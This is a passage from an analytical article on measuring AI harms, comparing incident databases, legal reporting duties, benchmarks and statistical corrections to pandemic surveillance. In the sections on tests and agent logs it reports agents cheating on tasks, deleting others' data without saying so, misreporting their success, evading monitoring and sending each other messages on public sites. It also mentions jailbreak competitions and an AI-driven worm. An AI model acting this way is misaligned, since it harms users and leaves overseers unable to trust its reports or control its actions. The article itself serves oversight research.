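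The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also starts from news but uses software to find articles and group them by event. It includes hazards as well as incidents and displays monthly counts, so it looks more like a pandemic dashboard. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's entries by cause and type of risk, with categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository.

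The AI Incident Database (AIID), the MIT tracker and the OECD monitor are all open to everyone, but they are not independent of one another. The MIT tracker can't confirm a trend in the AIID because it uses the same incidents, and the OECD monitor depends on much of the same journalism. Johns Hopkins had the same problem when its dashboard drew on other aggregators, but its staff could call a health department to confirm a number, whereas most AI incidents have no equivalent office to contact.

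News-based entries can arrive very late. In September 2026 the AIID added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife. A local television station had reported it in October 2022. That same week the database added a knife attack on three children in Zurich in October 2024, after an indictment alleged that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. More volunteers might have found the Kansas story years earlier, but they could not have identified the Zurich attack as an AI incident from the initial news reports, because AI's alleged role became public only with the court case. Even for incidents involving self-driving cars, which attract a lot of attention, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days.

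Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three each covered many people, including one based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them from the three entries that covered many people.

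Journalists also prefer sudden, dramatic events, and English-language stories are over-represented, so a slow harm spread over many people may never enter a database. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a smaller project by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects the minor failures that newspapers ignore. It gathers users' complaints about agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and uses a language model to sort them. It lists 3,607 reports, none of them verified. About 79 percent describe negligible or minor harm, while 121 describe severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible damage.

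### Reports required by law

Databases compiled from news reports depend on someone telling a journalist about an incident. A legal duty to report falls on the company itself, which is often the first to know. The European Union's AI Act places such a duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73), and on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk (Article 55).

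Both duties concern "serious incidents". *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) lists the four outcomes that qualify: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An outcome qualifies whether the AI system caused it directly or indirectly.

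Suppose an employer discovers that its screening software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. As the deployer, the employer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the national authority that supervises such products. The provider must report to that authority as soon as it has established a causal link, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

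In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their providers significantly change the design, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Regulators will therefore have to wait years for a complete count of serious incidents from high-risk AI, and will see incidents from new systems first.

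The duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. Article 55 already requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, accepted deadlines similar to those in Article 73.

The Act's threshold for a serious incident excludes some events that a monitoring team would want to know about. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a group of its agents had written messages to each other on several public websites, including a disused German-language wiki. Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks. Hennis argues that the Act would not have required OpenAI to report this, since nobody was hurt and the messages hardly amount to serious property damage. No regulator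 has ruled on that reading, but it seems right. Public health agencies usually want to hear about a new virus before it has killed anyone, but the Act's definition excludes comparable early warnings about AI.

American law is narrower still. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

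New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Members of the public will also be able to report, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. A report must include the date of the event, a plain description of it, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The last item matters because companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside can observe them.

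The public will see very little of this material. Mengesha and colleagues found that neither California nor New York requires individual reports to be published, and that the EU's two kinds of report go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's emergency services office is to issue anonymised annual summaries from 2027, and New York's new office will also publish annual reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). Officials could therefore see an incident within days, while outside researchers might wait a year for a total. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no country elsewhere that required AI-specific incident reports.

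Self-driving cars are subject to a better reporting requirement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions, and it also has records of the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare incidents found in news reports with an official count and convert that count into a rate per mile. For chatbots, the number of conversations could take the place of miles. Providers know that number, but none of the laws described here requires them to include it in an incident report.

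### Repeating the same test on every model

Outsiders who can't see usage records can still test the models. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results that covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company tests new models soon after release and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

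Gray Swan's benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying whatever checks their work without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan gives each agent 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeats each variant five times, and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

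Cheating rates varied widely across 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

The test gives every model the same tasks, so uneven testing can't distort the comparison as it did with COVID-19 case counts. It suits a dashboard because each release adds a comparable point. But the cheating rate does not carry over to everyday use, because the average gives equal weight to 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, while real users may spend most of their time on tasks where cheating is easier or harder than in the test.

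By contrast, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The two results are compatible because different tasks offer different opportunities to cheat and the institute tested earlier models. Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested.

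Gray Swan also runs public competitions where people try to make anonymous models break their rules. In the November 2026 challenge, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4 percent for the least. Unlike a fixed list of questions, competitors adapt as they go, as real attackers do. But they are competing for prizes, so the success rate measures how well a model resists attack, and the amount of misuse in ordinary service remains unknown.

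### Agents on private machines and open-weight models

A few researchers have examined what agents do in real work, using logs that users agreed to share. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research organisation. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own staff. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about the same share. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

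A rate of 2 percent is high for software that people use all day, because someone who starts ten sessions a day would encounter a severe case of each kind about once a week. The estimate reflects everyday use better than Gray Swan's does, but people who share their logs may differ from those who don't. A bank, for example, is unlikely to contribute its programmers' sessions to a public dataset.

Logs of this kind seem to be good evidence, provided someone keeps and reads them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of confirmed cases, includes 25 in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That may change as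 agents improve.

Who can observe an AI system in use depends on where the model runs. If an agent on a programmer's laptop uses Claude over the internet, Anthropic receives the text the agent sends to the model and the commands the model sends back. Anthropic does not see later results, such as a customer discovering after two weeks that the resulting program has lost an order. If the same agent uses an open-weight model stored on the laptop, the model's provider receives nothing, and the only record is on the programmer's disk.

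The gap is smaller when customers rent computers to run open-weight models. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company offering such a model still receives and processes usage data, so a government could ask it for that data. Collecting usage data at scale becomes very difficult once thousands of people and small companies run copies on their own hardware. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and deploy agents.

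They also criticise New York's law for deciding which models to cover by how much money and computing power went into training them. A model that was cheap to train can do serious damage when it has the right tools. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread. A criminal using such a worm would leave no usage records with any provider and would have no reason to file an incident report, so the damage would be the first sign of the attack.

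### Signs of harm in other statistics

Some effects of AI may show up first in data that nobody collected to monitor AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is a rise from fewer than 7 a day to about 52. The breached organisations file these reports, so they can include attacks that no AI provider could see because the attackers used open-weight models.

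The connection to AI is weak in this case. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counts unauthorised access of every kind, and victims can usually see what an attacker did but not which tools the attacker used. Other causes could produce a similar jump. For example, a single attack on a supplier that serves 300 companies could lead to 300 reports. The figure is worth investigating, but it is a poor measure of how much harm AI is causing.

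On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Because it links the attacks to particular methods, its statement is much better evidence of AI's role than the Japanese total is. But "a marked rise" is not a figure that can be plotted or compared with next month's. The agency also found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not new in kind, so a change in their number would be easier to detect than a new type of damage.

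### Connecting the sources

Providers can see the kind of resold access described in the British account. Clio helped Anthropic find accounts that were reselling Claude without permission, and the company removed them. A provider that finds a reseller may never learn which businesses the reseller's customers attacked, and those businesses know about the attacks but not the reseller. Someone with both the provider's and the businesses' records could check whether the attacks declined after the provider closed the accounts.

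Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments link three kinds of information: how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They would also tie the findings to specific responses, such as a new safeguard. Companies that host models usually have the first kind of information, and application developers usually have the second. Outside observation often works better for the third.

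The proposed list of data that governments could request is modest. It includes the volume of use by industry and region, the purpose of requests (screening job applications or giving medical advice, for instance), how often agents use tools, and counts of refused requests and closed accounts. The volume of use would probably be the most valuable item for the effort involved, because it is needed to turn incident counts into rates.

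Britain's Office for National Statistics tracks spending using aggregated data from payment companies, without seeing individual purchases. AI providers could share totals in a similar way, either voluntarily or by law. Voluntary sharing is quicker to arrange, but Stein and colleagues warn that the companies with the best relations with government may provide the most data, which would make them appear to have more problems than companies that provide none. Compulsory sharing avoids this but requires officials who know exactly what to ask for. Both raise privacy concerns, and a breakdown of use by industry could show competitors where to find new customers.

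Little information about AI systems' data, model components and incidents is shared yet, and Rao and colleagues still listed this among the main obstacles in March 2026. The EU's July amendments do bring some reports together. A company that provides both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will generally report serious incidents with that system to the AI Office, which also receives the Article 55 reports. The AI Office will therefore be able to compare failures in the company's product with failures in the underlying model. It must also pass the incident information to the national authority. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model will still report serious incidents through the national channel.

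Each AI source has a rough counterpart among the pandemic data, though it usually lacks something that made the pandemic source useful.

| AI data source | Who holds it, and how soon | Who may see it | Nearest pandemic counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records and summaries such as Clio | Providers and deployers, within seconds | Authorised staff; the public gets occasional summaries | Hospital admission records | The holder also makes or sells the product under scrutiny |
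| Incident databases | AIID, OECD and MIT, after days to years | Everyone | The early Johns Hopkins map, built partly from news | Usually no health department can confirm an entry |
| Legally required reports | EU, national and state authorities, mostly within 2 to 15 days | Officials; annual summaries in California and New York | Case reports to the Robert Koch Institute | Few companies and only severe events; no daily publication |
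| Repeated outside tests | Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, often within weeks of a release | Everyone sees Gray Swan's scores, but the test items are private | Laboratory studies of a new virus variant | Results describe set tasks, without showing how often the behaviour occurs in use |
| Shared agent logs and user complaints | Researchers, at irregular intervals | Largely public | Readers' messages to Johns Hopkins about new cases | Volunteers may not resemble other users |
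| Effects in other statistics | Privacy regulators and security agencies, within weeks | Published totals and statements | School absences in Hong Kong's influenza dashboard | Many other causes can move the number |

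## Correcting counts for delay, missing reports and growing use

Most sources on AI incidents produce counts, and a count can double without anything becoming more dangerous. The number in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded so far

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a month with a medical chatbot, 2 in every million cause harm, and one harm in ten reaches an incident database. The database then gains 20 incidents a month. It would gain 40 if use doubled, if the chatbot became twice as harmful, or if journalists began finding two harms in ten. The count alone can't distinguish these cases, though the chatbot has become more harmful in only one of them.

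Some harms are missing from the count because the reports are late, and others because nobody ever reports them. Late reports are easier to correct for, since past data show how long reports usually take.

### Estimating the reports still to come

A nowcast differs from a forecast in that the events have already happened, but nobody has recorded all of them yet, as *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) explains. Insurers developed the basic method because they must set money aside for accidents whose victims have yet to file a claim. In its simplest form it is a single division:

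nowcast = reports received so far ÷ share normally received by now

Suppose a health office has received 40 reports of this week's cases. In past weeks that are now complete, 25 percent of reports had typically arrived by this point, for example 50 of an eventual 200. The office therefore estimates 40 ÷ 0.25 = 160 cases for this week.

Correcting for delay can turn an apparent fall in cases into a rise. Suppose the office has 126 reports for the previous week, and 90 percent of a week's reports have normally arrived by this point. The estimate for that week is then 140. Cases rose from 140 to 160 by the corrected figures, even though the raw count fell from 126 to 40.

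A small error in the share changes the estimate a lot. With a share of 20 percent instead of 25, the estimate would be 200, and with 30 percent it would be 133. Even if the share is exactly right, chance variation in how many reports arrive early leaves a range of roughly 120 to 200.

The method also fails when the reported count is zero, because zero divided by any share is still zero. Simpson, Lauren and colleagues (2022) found in *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects* that from July 2021 the Johns Hopkins data showed no new cases in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, on any weekend day. The state had published nothing at weekends. A nowcast has to treat such days as missing and estimate their counts from the surrounding days.

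### Eight nowcasts in Germany

In November 2021, Germany made the seven-day hospitalisation incidence its main indicator for deciding on restrictions. The indicator is the number of people per 100,000 whose positive test was registered in a seven-day period and who ended up in hospital. A patient whose test was registered on 1 December and who entered hospital on the 10th raised the figure for 1 December. This made the indicator hard to nowcast, because the delay included the time people took to become seriously ill as well as the time hospitals took to report them.

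Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, measured how incomplete the official hospitalisation figures were. The figure for a given day initially included 50 to 60 percent of the hospitalisations it would eventually count. After two weeks it included about 85 percent, and after 70 days it would still grow by more than 3 percent. A plot of the official series therefore showed a decline in the most recent days, whether or not hospitalisations were actually falling.

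Eight models, from university groups, the Robert Koch Institute and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, produced a new estimate every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. The researchers registered their evaluation plan in advance and compared the estimates with the data as of 8 August 2022. They used an error score that penalises estimates far from the final value, needlessly wide ranges and ranges that miss the final value. Nationally, most models cut the error of the uncorrected figures by about 80 percent, and the best cut it by about 90 percent. A plain average of all eight models did best for the most recent few days.

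That is a large improvement from a fairly simple idea, but the models were much worse at estimating uncertainty. A 95 percent range should contain the final value 95 times out of 100, and almost all the models' ranges contained it less often. Most teams had assumed that no report would take longer than about 40 days, so they missed the late additions and their estimates were slightly too low. The two models with the most realistic ranges based them on the errors in their earlier estimates, a method any monitoring team could copy if it keeps its old estimates.

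All the models relied on some pattern staying the same, and they failed when it changed. In mid-November 2021, hospitals in Saxony were overwhelmed and reporting slowed down, so the nowcasts for the state were too low. If half the reports normally arrive on time and the share drops to a quarter, a model that still assumes half will estimate only half the true number. In Bremen, the nowcasts were too high in January 2022 because the authorities later deleted some of the hospitalisations they had reported. The best model, which used confirmed cases to predict admissions, overestimated them when the milder Omicron variant arrived and a smaller share of infected people needed hospital care.

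The legal rules applied thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 to the uncorrected same-day value rather than to the nowcasts. That value was typically more than 75 percent complete in Bremen but less than 50 percent complete in Saxony. A published value of 3 therefore meant a final value below 4 in Bremen but above 6, the next threshold, in Saxony. As a result, the same rule was stricter in some states than in others. Wolffram and colleagues accept that a binding rule needs a simple, unambiguous number, and that a statistical model with many adjustable settings would be difficult to write into law.

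### How late AI incidents appear

For self-driving cars, the average delay of 170 days that Abraham and colleagues found suggests that a chart of recent incidents would be nearly empty. How empty depends on the shape of the delays. The simplest assumption is that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which an unreported incident is equally likely to surface tomorrow whether it happened last week or last year. The share of incidents visible after *t* days is then 1 − e^(−t/170). That is 16 percent for an incident 30 days old and close to zero for one that happened yesterday. If incidents occur evenly over the last 30 days, the average share is

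1 − (170 ÷ 30) × (1 − e^(−30/170)) ≈ 0.083

So only about 8 percent of the last month's incidents would be visible, and each one in the database would represent about 12.

But the exponential assumption overestimates how many reports arrive late. It implies that a third take longer than six months, whereas Abraham and colleagues found that about 95 percent arrived within that time. They tried several distributions and chose a log-normal one, in which most delays are short and a few are extremely long. In their fitted distribution, half of all reports arrive within about 17 days, and about 44 percent of the last 30 days' incidents would be visible. Each visible incident would then represent 2.3 actual incidents instead of 12. The average delay is a poor basis for a correction because a few incidents reported years later can dominate it.

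Delays also differ between kinds of incident. Since 2021, half of the deepfake incidents (realistic fake images, video or audio) have come to light within a day, and the average delay is 17 days. Applying the correction for self-driving incidents to deepfakes would show a false surge every month. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) found the same problem in a database of armed conflict, where delays varied substantially between African countries. A dashboard for AI incidents would need a separate delay estimate for each type of harm, and probably for each language. These estimates are hard to make when some types have only a few dozen incidents.

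Abraham and colleagues capped their correction to the latest month's deepfake count at a factor of five, so that a nearly empty month would not produce an absurd estimate. The cap is sensible, but it will leave the count too low if delays grow longer. They also discarded any delay of more than five years. The delay data can include only incidents that have surfaced, so those that take longest to surface are always under-represented, much as the German teams missed admissions that took longer than 40 days to appear.

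### Reports that never come

A nowcast can't account for harm that nobody will ever report, so an analyst needs outside evidence about what share of victims report it. Mengesha and colleagues give an example from investment fraud. The FBI's complaint centre received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated media. Surveys suggest that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public authority or a consumer organisation. Multiplying the complaints by roughly 20 gives around 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

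These totals are uncertain because the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and nobody knows how many of the complaints involved AI. The trend is less affected. Complaints rose by a factor of about 1.5, and if the share of victims who report stays constant, multiplying both years by 20 to correct for missing reports doesn't change that factor.

That condition is easy to break. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes two studies of road accidents with animals. In one, researchers deleted more and more records of collisions with deer and moose, and their statistical model still worked until about 70 percent were missing. In the other, from North Dakota, a policy change cut the number of reported collisions far below what was usable. New reporting duties for AI incidents will soon take effect in New York and the EU, and the number of reports to regulators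 should then rise even if AI systems have become no more harmful.

The share can also change when the rules stay the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of use. It notes that people report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, but that each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine, much as newspapers no longer cover most car crashes. The paper finds that incidents have grown more slowly than use, but suggests that growing under-reporting is probably by far the stronger effect. Part of the apparent improvement in safety may therefore be due to reduced press coverage.

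When nobody knows how much the share of harms reported has changed, an analyst can give a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the possible fraction of unreported incidents grows. For example, suppose reports double from one year to the next, while the share of harms reported could have changed by anything from halving to doubling. The true number of harms could then have changed by anything from staying the same to quadrupling. A range this wide is unsatisfying on a dashboard, but a single line showing a 100 percent rise in harms would be more precise than the evidence allows.

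Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, and that none of its counts measures the risk of a particular company's products.

### Dividing by use

Dividing incidents by exposure, here the number of conversations, corrects for growing use. As with the complaints about medical advice in the first section, if incidents double while conversations triple, harm per conversation falls by a third even though twice as many people are harmed.

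Real figures for self-driving cars follow nearly the same pattern. Mengesha and colleagues used crash reports that American companies must file with the federal road safety agency. The number of reports rose 1.9-fold, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars' mileage grew 3.3-fold, from 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles.

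The crash reports are good evidence, although the agency warns that some are duplicates. The 2025 mileage is a much rougher estimate, which Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from the figures of one company, Waymo. They put Waymo's share of all self-driving miles between 49 and 68 percent. At the lower share, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and at the higher share about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate fell at either share, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

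The choice of denominator is less obvious for chatbots. If incidents and users both double while conversations triple, harm per user stays the same but harm per conversation falls by a third. A parent who wants to know whether a child is safe with a chatbot needs the rate per user, while an engineer who has changed the chatbot's replies would learn more from the rate per conversation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues for this reason that exposure is part of the question, and that analysts should define it before they count anything.

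Incident counts that are not divided by use tend to make the biggest companies look the most dangerous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies involved and found more for OpenAI than for any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. ChatGPT has so many users that one would expect a high count even if it were safer than its rivals. The incident databases also over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries, and dividing by use doesn't correct for that.

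### Six phases for self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues combined these corrections and tested whether the result was good enough to guide policy. They began with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which 565 news reports had covered over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. Since data this thin can't support an exact rate, they aimed for something coarser and assigned each month to one of six phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic:

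- no evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has noticed one
- rare occurrence: isolated incidents, at a very low rate for the amount of use
- rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use, and effective controls are missing
- endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level
- endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm
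- rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work

The phases are meant to help officials decide where to spend their time. A harm in the first two might need only occasional attention, while rapid expansion would justify an immediate investigation.

California's mandatory collision reports made a test possible. Abraham and colleagues ran the same classification on the official collisions and on the news-based incidents, and compared the results from January 2019 to February 2025. The two series had almost nothing in common. Their correlation was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Shifting the news series by two months to allow for late reporting raised it only to 0.20, which chance could explain, so delay was not the main problem. The two series fell into the same phase in 15 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced about 10 percent.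 (The paper counts 85 months in a period that has 74, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

The self-driving company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but the news-based series rose slightly in the following months because the story attracted so much coverage. A regulator who relied on the news-based series might have concluded that taking the cars off the road had made matters worse.

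The comparison is a little unfair because the two series count such different things that they were never likely to match closely. The news database includes incidents from outside California, cars with a human driver in charge, and a case about the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. The official record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. Still, for most AI harms the news-based series is the only one available, and here it could not substitute for the collision record.

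No month landed in either of the two "rare" phases, even though the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month. The rule compares each month with the long-run average, which was only 0.6 incidents, so a single incident made a month look worse than usual. To correct for exposure, Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents by 23.4 million miles to get 1.67 per million miles, but this was flawed because only the miles were limited to California. The rate appeared to decline over time, but chance could easily produce a decline of that size.

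Abraham and colleagues concluded that such models are inadequate on their own, and that panels of experts should decide on the phase, with the models as one input. To show how a panel could do this, they read the news reports themselves. They left out Tesla's cars because a human was supervising them, and assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars less safe, so the risk would depend mainly on the miles driven. From the reports alone, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

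Their evidence that the models failed is much stronger than their evidence that experts would succeed, because they already knew the history and did not test a separate panel that lacked the official data. Their assumption about safety also rules out a software update that accidentally makes the cars more dangerous, which a monitor should be looking for. Expert judgement seems necessary with data this poor, but we don't yet know how well it works.

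### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, because anonymous users make them on their own computers and nobody counts the attempts. Abraham and colleagues instead used GitHub stars, which programmers give to projects roughly as one bookmarks a page. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake programs and halved the weight of each star every two years, since old tools fall out of use.

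They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents each month from the stars, the general trend and the number of Google searches for "deepfake", which stood in for public attention. They measured risk as the difference between the actual and predicted numbers. The raw incident count surged in 2023, but the adjusted risk had already risen in March 2022, and it remained high on average for the next 43 months. Changing the settings moved the date of the rise by up to six months but did not eliminate the rise.

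The rise looks real, but stars are a weak measure of use. Giving one takes almost no effort, and someone who downloads a program once can produce a thousand fakes with it. Websites that make deepfakes for paying customers may have no stars at all. This weakness matters most at the end of the series. Between February and September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, yet the adjusted risk had returned almost to its historical average because the number of stars had grown so much. Perhaps the average tool had become less harmful, but it is just as possible that stars had grown faster than actual use. Abraham and colleagues leave the question open.

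They also labelled the years since March 2022 endemic and *unmitigated*, because no measure had demonstrably reduced the risk for good. Under the six-phase rules, those years count as endemic and *mitigated*. Their judgement is reasonable, but the two labels would lead a minister to opposite conclusions about whether existing policy is working, and the choice between them did not come from the data.

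### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues replace the phases with a comparison of two periods. They first write a question with four parts, abbreviated SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. In their main example, they consider conversations in which Americans turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these per calendar year the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Fixing the question prevents an analyst from counting deaths in one year and bad replies in the next.

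They then estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available:

1. direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports
2. a combination of partial sources
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate at all, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

They base their confidence in the result on the weaker of the two estimates. Finally, they use the trends to assign the question to one of four trajectories, or call it unclassifiable if either trend is flat or too uncertain.

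| | Use is growing | Use is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating: needs an urgent response | Concentrating: needs protection for the people still exposed |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating: needs continued monitoring | Receding: may need nothing further |

For the self-harm question, the AI Incident Database's entries for 2024 and 2025 are not comparable, because the 2025 entries include safety tests and reports about whole populations of users. Counting all the cases in the 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which number 10,014 to 110,025, would imply that harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year. Counting only the entries about individuals gives a rise from 2 to 6. The OECD's monitor shows a similar pattern. Its 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025 fall to 1 and 3 individual cases when duplicates and general reports are removed. The procedure that Mengesha and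 colleagues wrote for the database also rules out inferring a trend when either year has fewer than three matches, so under that rule these entries can't show whether harm grew.

Their classification relies on their estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent of weekly users to these numbers, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's tests of its models, they assumed that 60 percent of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They arrived at 2.4 million harmful replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

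Harm therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the share of conversations with a harmful reply fell from 60 to 33 percent. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and ran a simulation with random errors of that size. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6 percent to mitigating, 31.6 percent to unclassifiable and 9.8 percent to escalating. The unclassifiable share is large because the method is designed to give lower confidence when the runs disagree on the direction. Harm per conversation falls in about 82 percent of the runs and rises in about 14 percent, and only the difference between these shares counts as classifiable.

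Unlike the database entries, these estimates measure the same thing in both years, but the direction of change is more credible than any of the numbers. Much of the similarity between the years is assumed, because OpenAI published the 0.15 percent in October 2025 and nobody knows whether it also held in early 2024. The entire improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and Mengesha and colleagues extended it to every other company's chatbot. If only ChatGPT had improved, and it handled two thirds of the conversations, the share of harmful replies would have fallen from 60 percent to about 42 percent in 2025, instead of to 33. OpenAI also ran its tests on especially challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones is probably lower, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high.

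Public dashboards should also use the label "mitigating" carefully. By these estimates, chatbots gave 1.6 million more harmful replies in 2025 than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues say the label should always appear with the underlying estimates, because it describes the trend and not the amount of harm.

Their method and the six phases give conflicting answers about self-driving cars. The rules of Abraham and colleagues put February 2025, their latest month, in rapid expansion, which is supposed to mean that incidents are growing faster than use. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory from 2024 to 2025 as mitigating, with a weight of 91 percent. Three researchers worked on both papers, but the papers used different data. The trajectory deserves more trust because it came from mandatory crash reports and an estimate of the miles driven, while the phase came from a few news stories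 in a month with no mileage data.

Where such data don't exist, Mengesha and colleagues leave the question unclassified. They could not classify wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, because nobody keeps an inventory of how often state and local police use the technology. They also could not classify cyberattacks on large financial companies or deepfake investment scams, because attackers don't report their failed attempts, so there is no measure of exposure. They suspect that deepfake scam attempts are rising faster than the number of victims, which would mean that people are getting better at recognising them, but they treat this as a guess.

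## Setting thresholds and raising alerts

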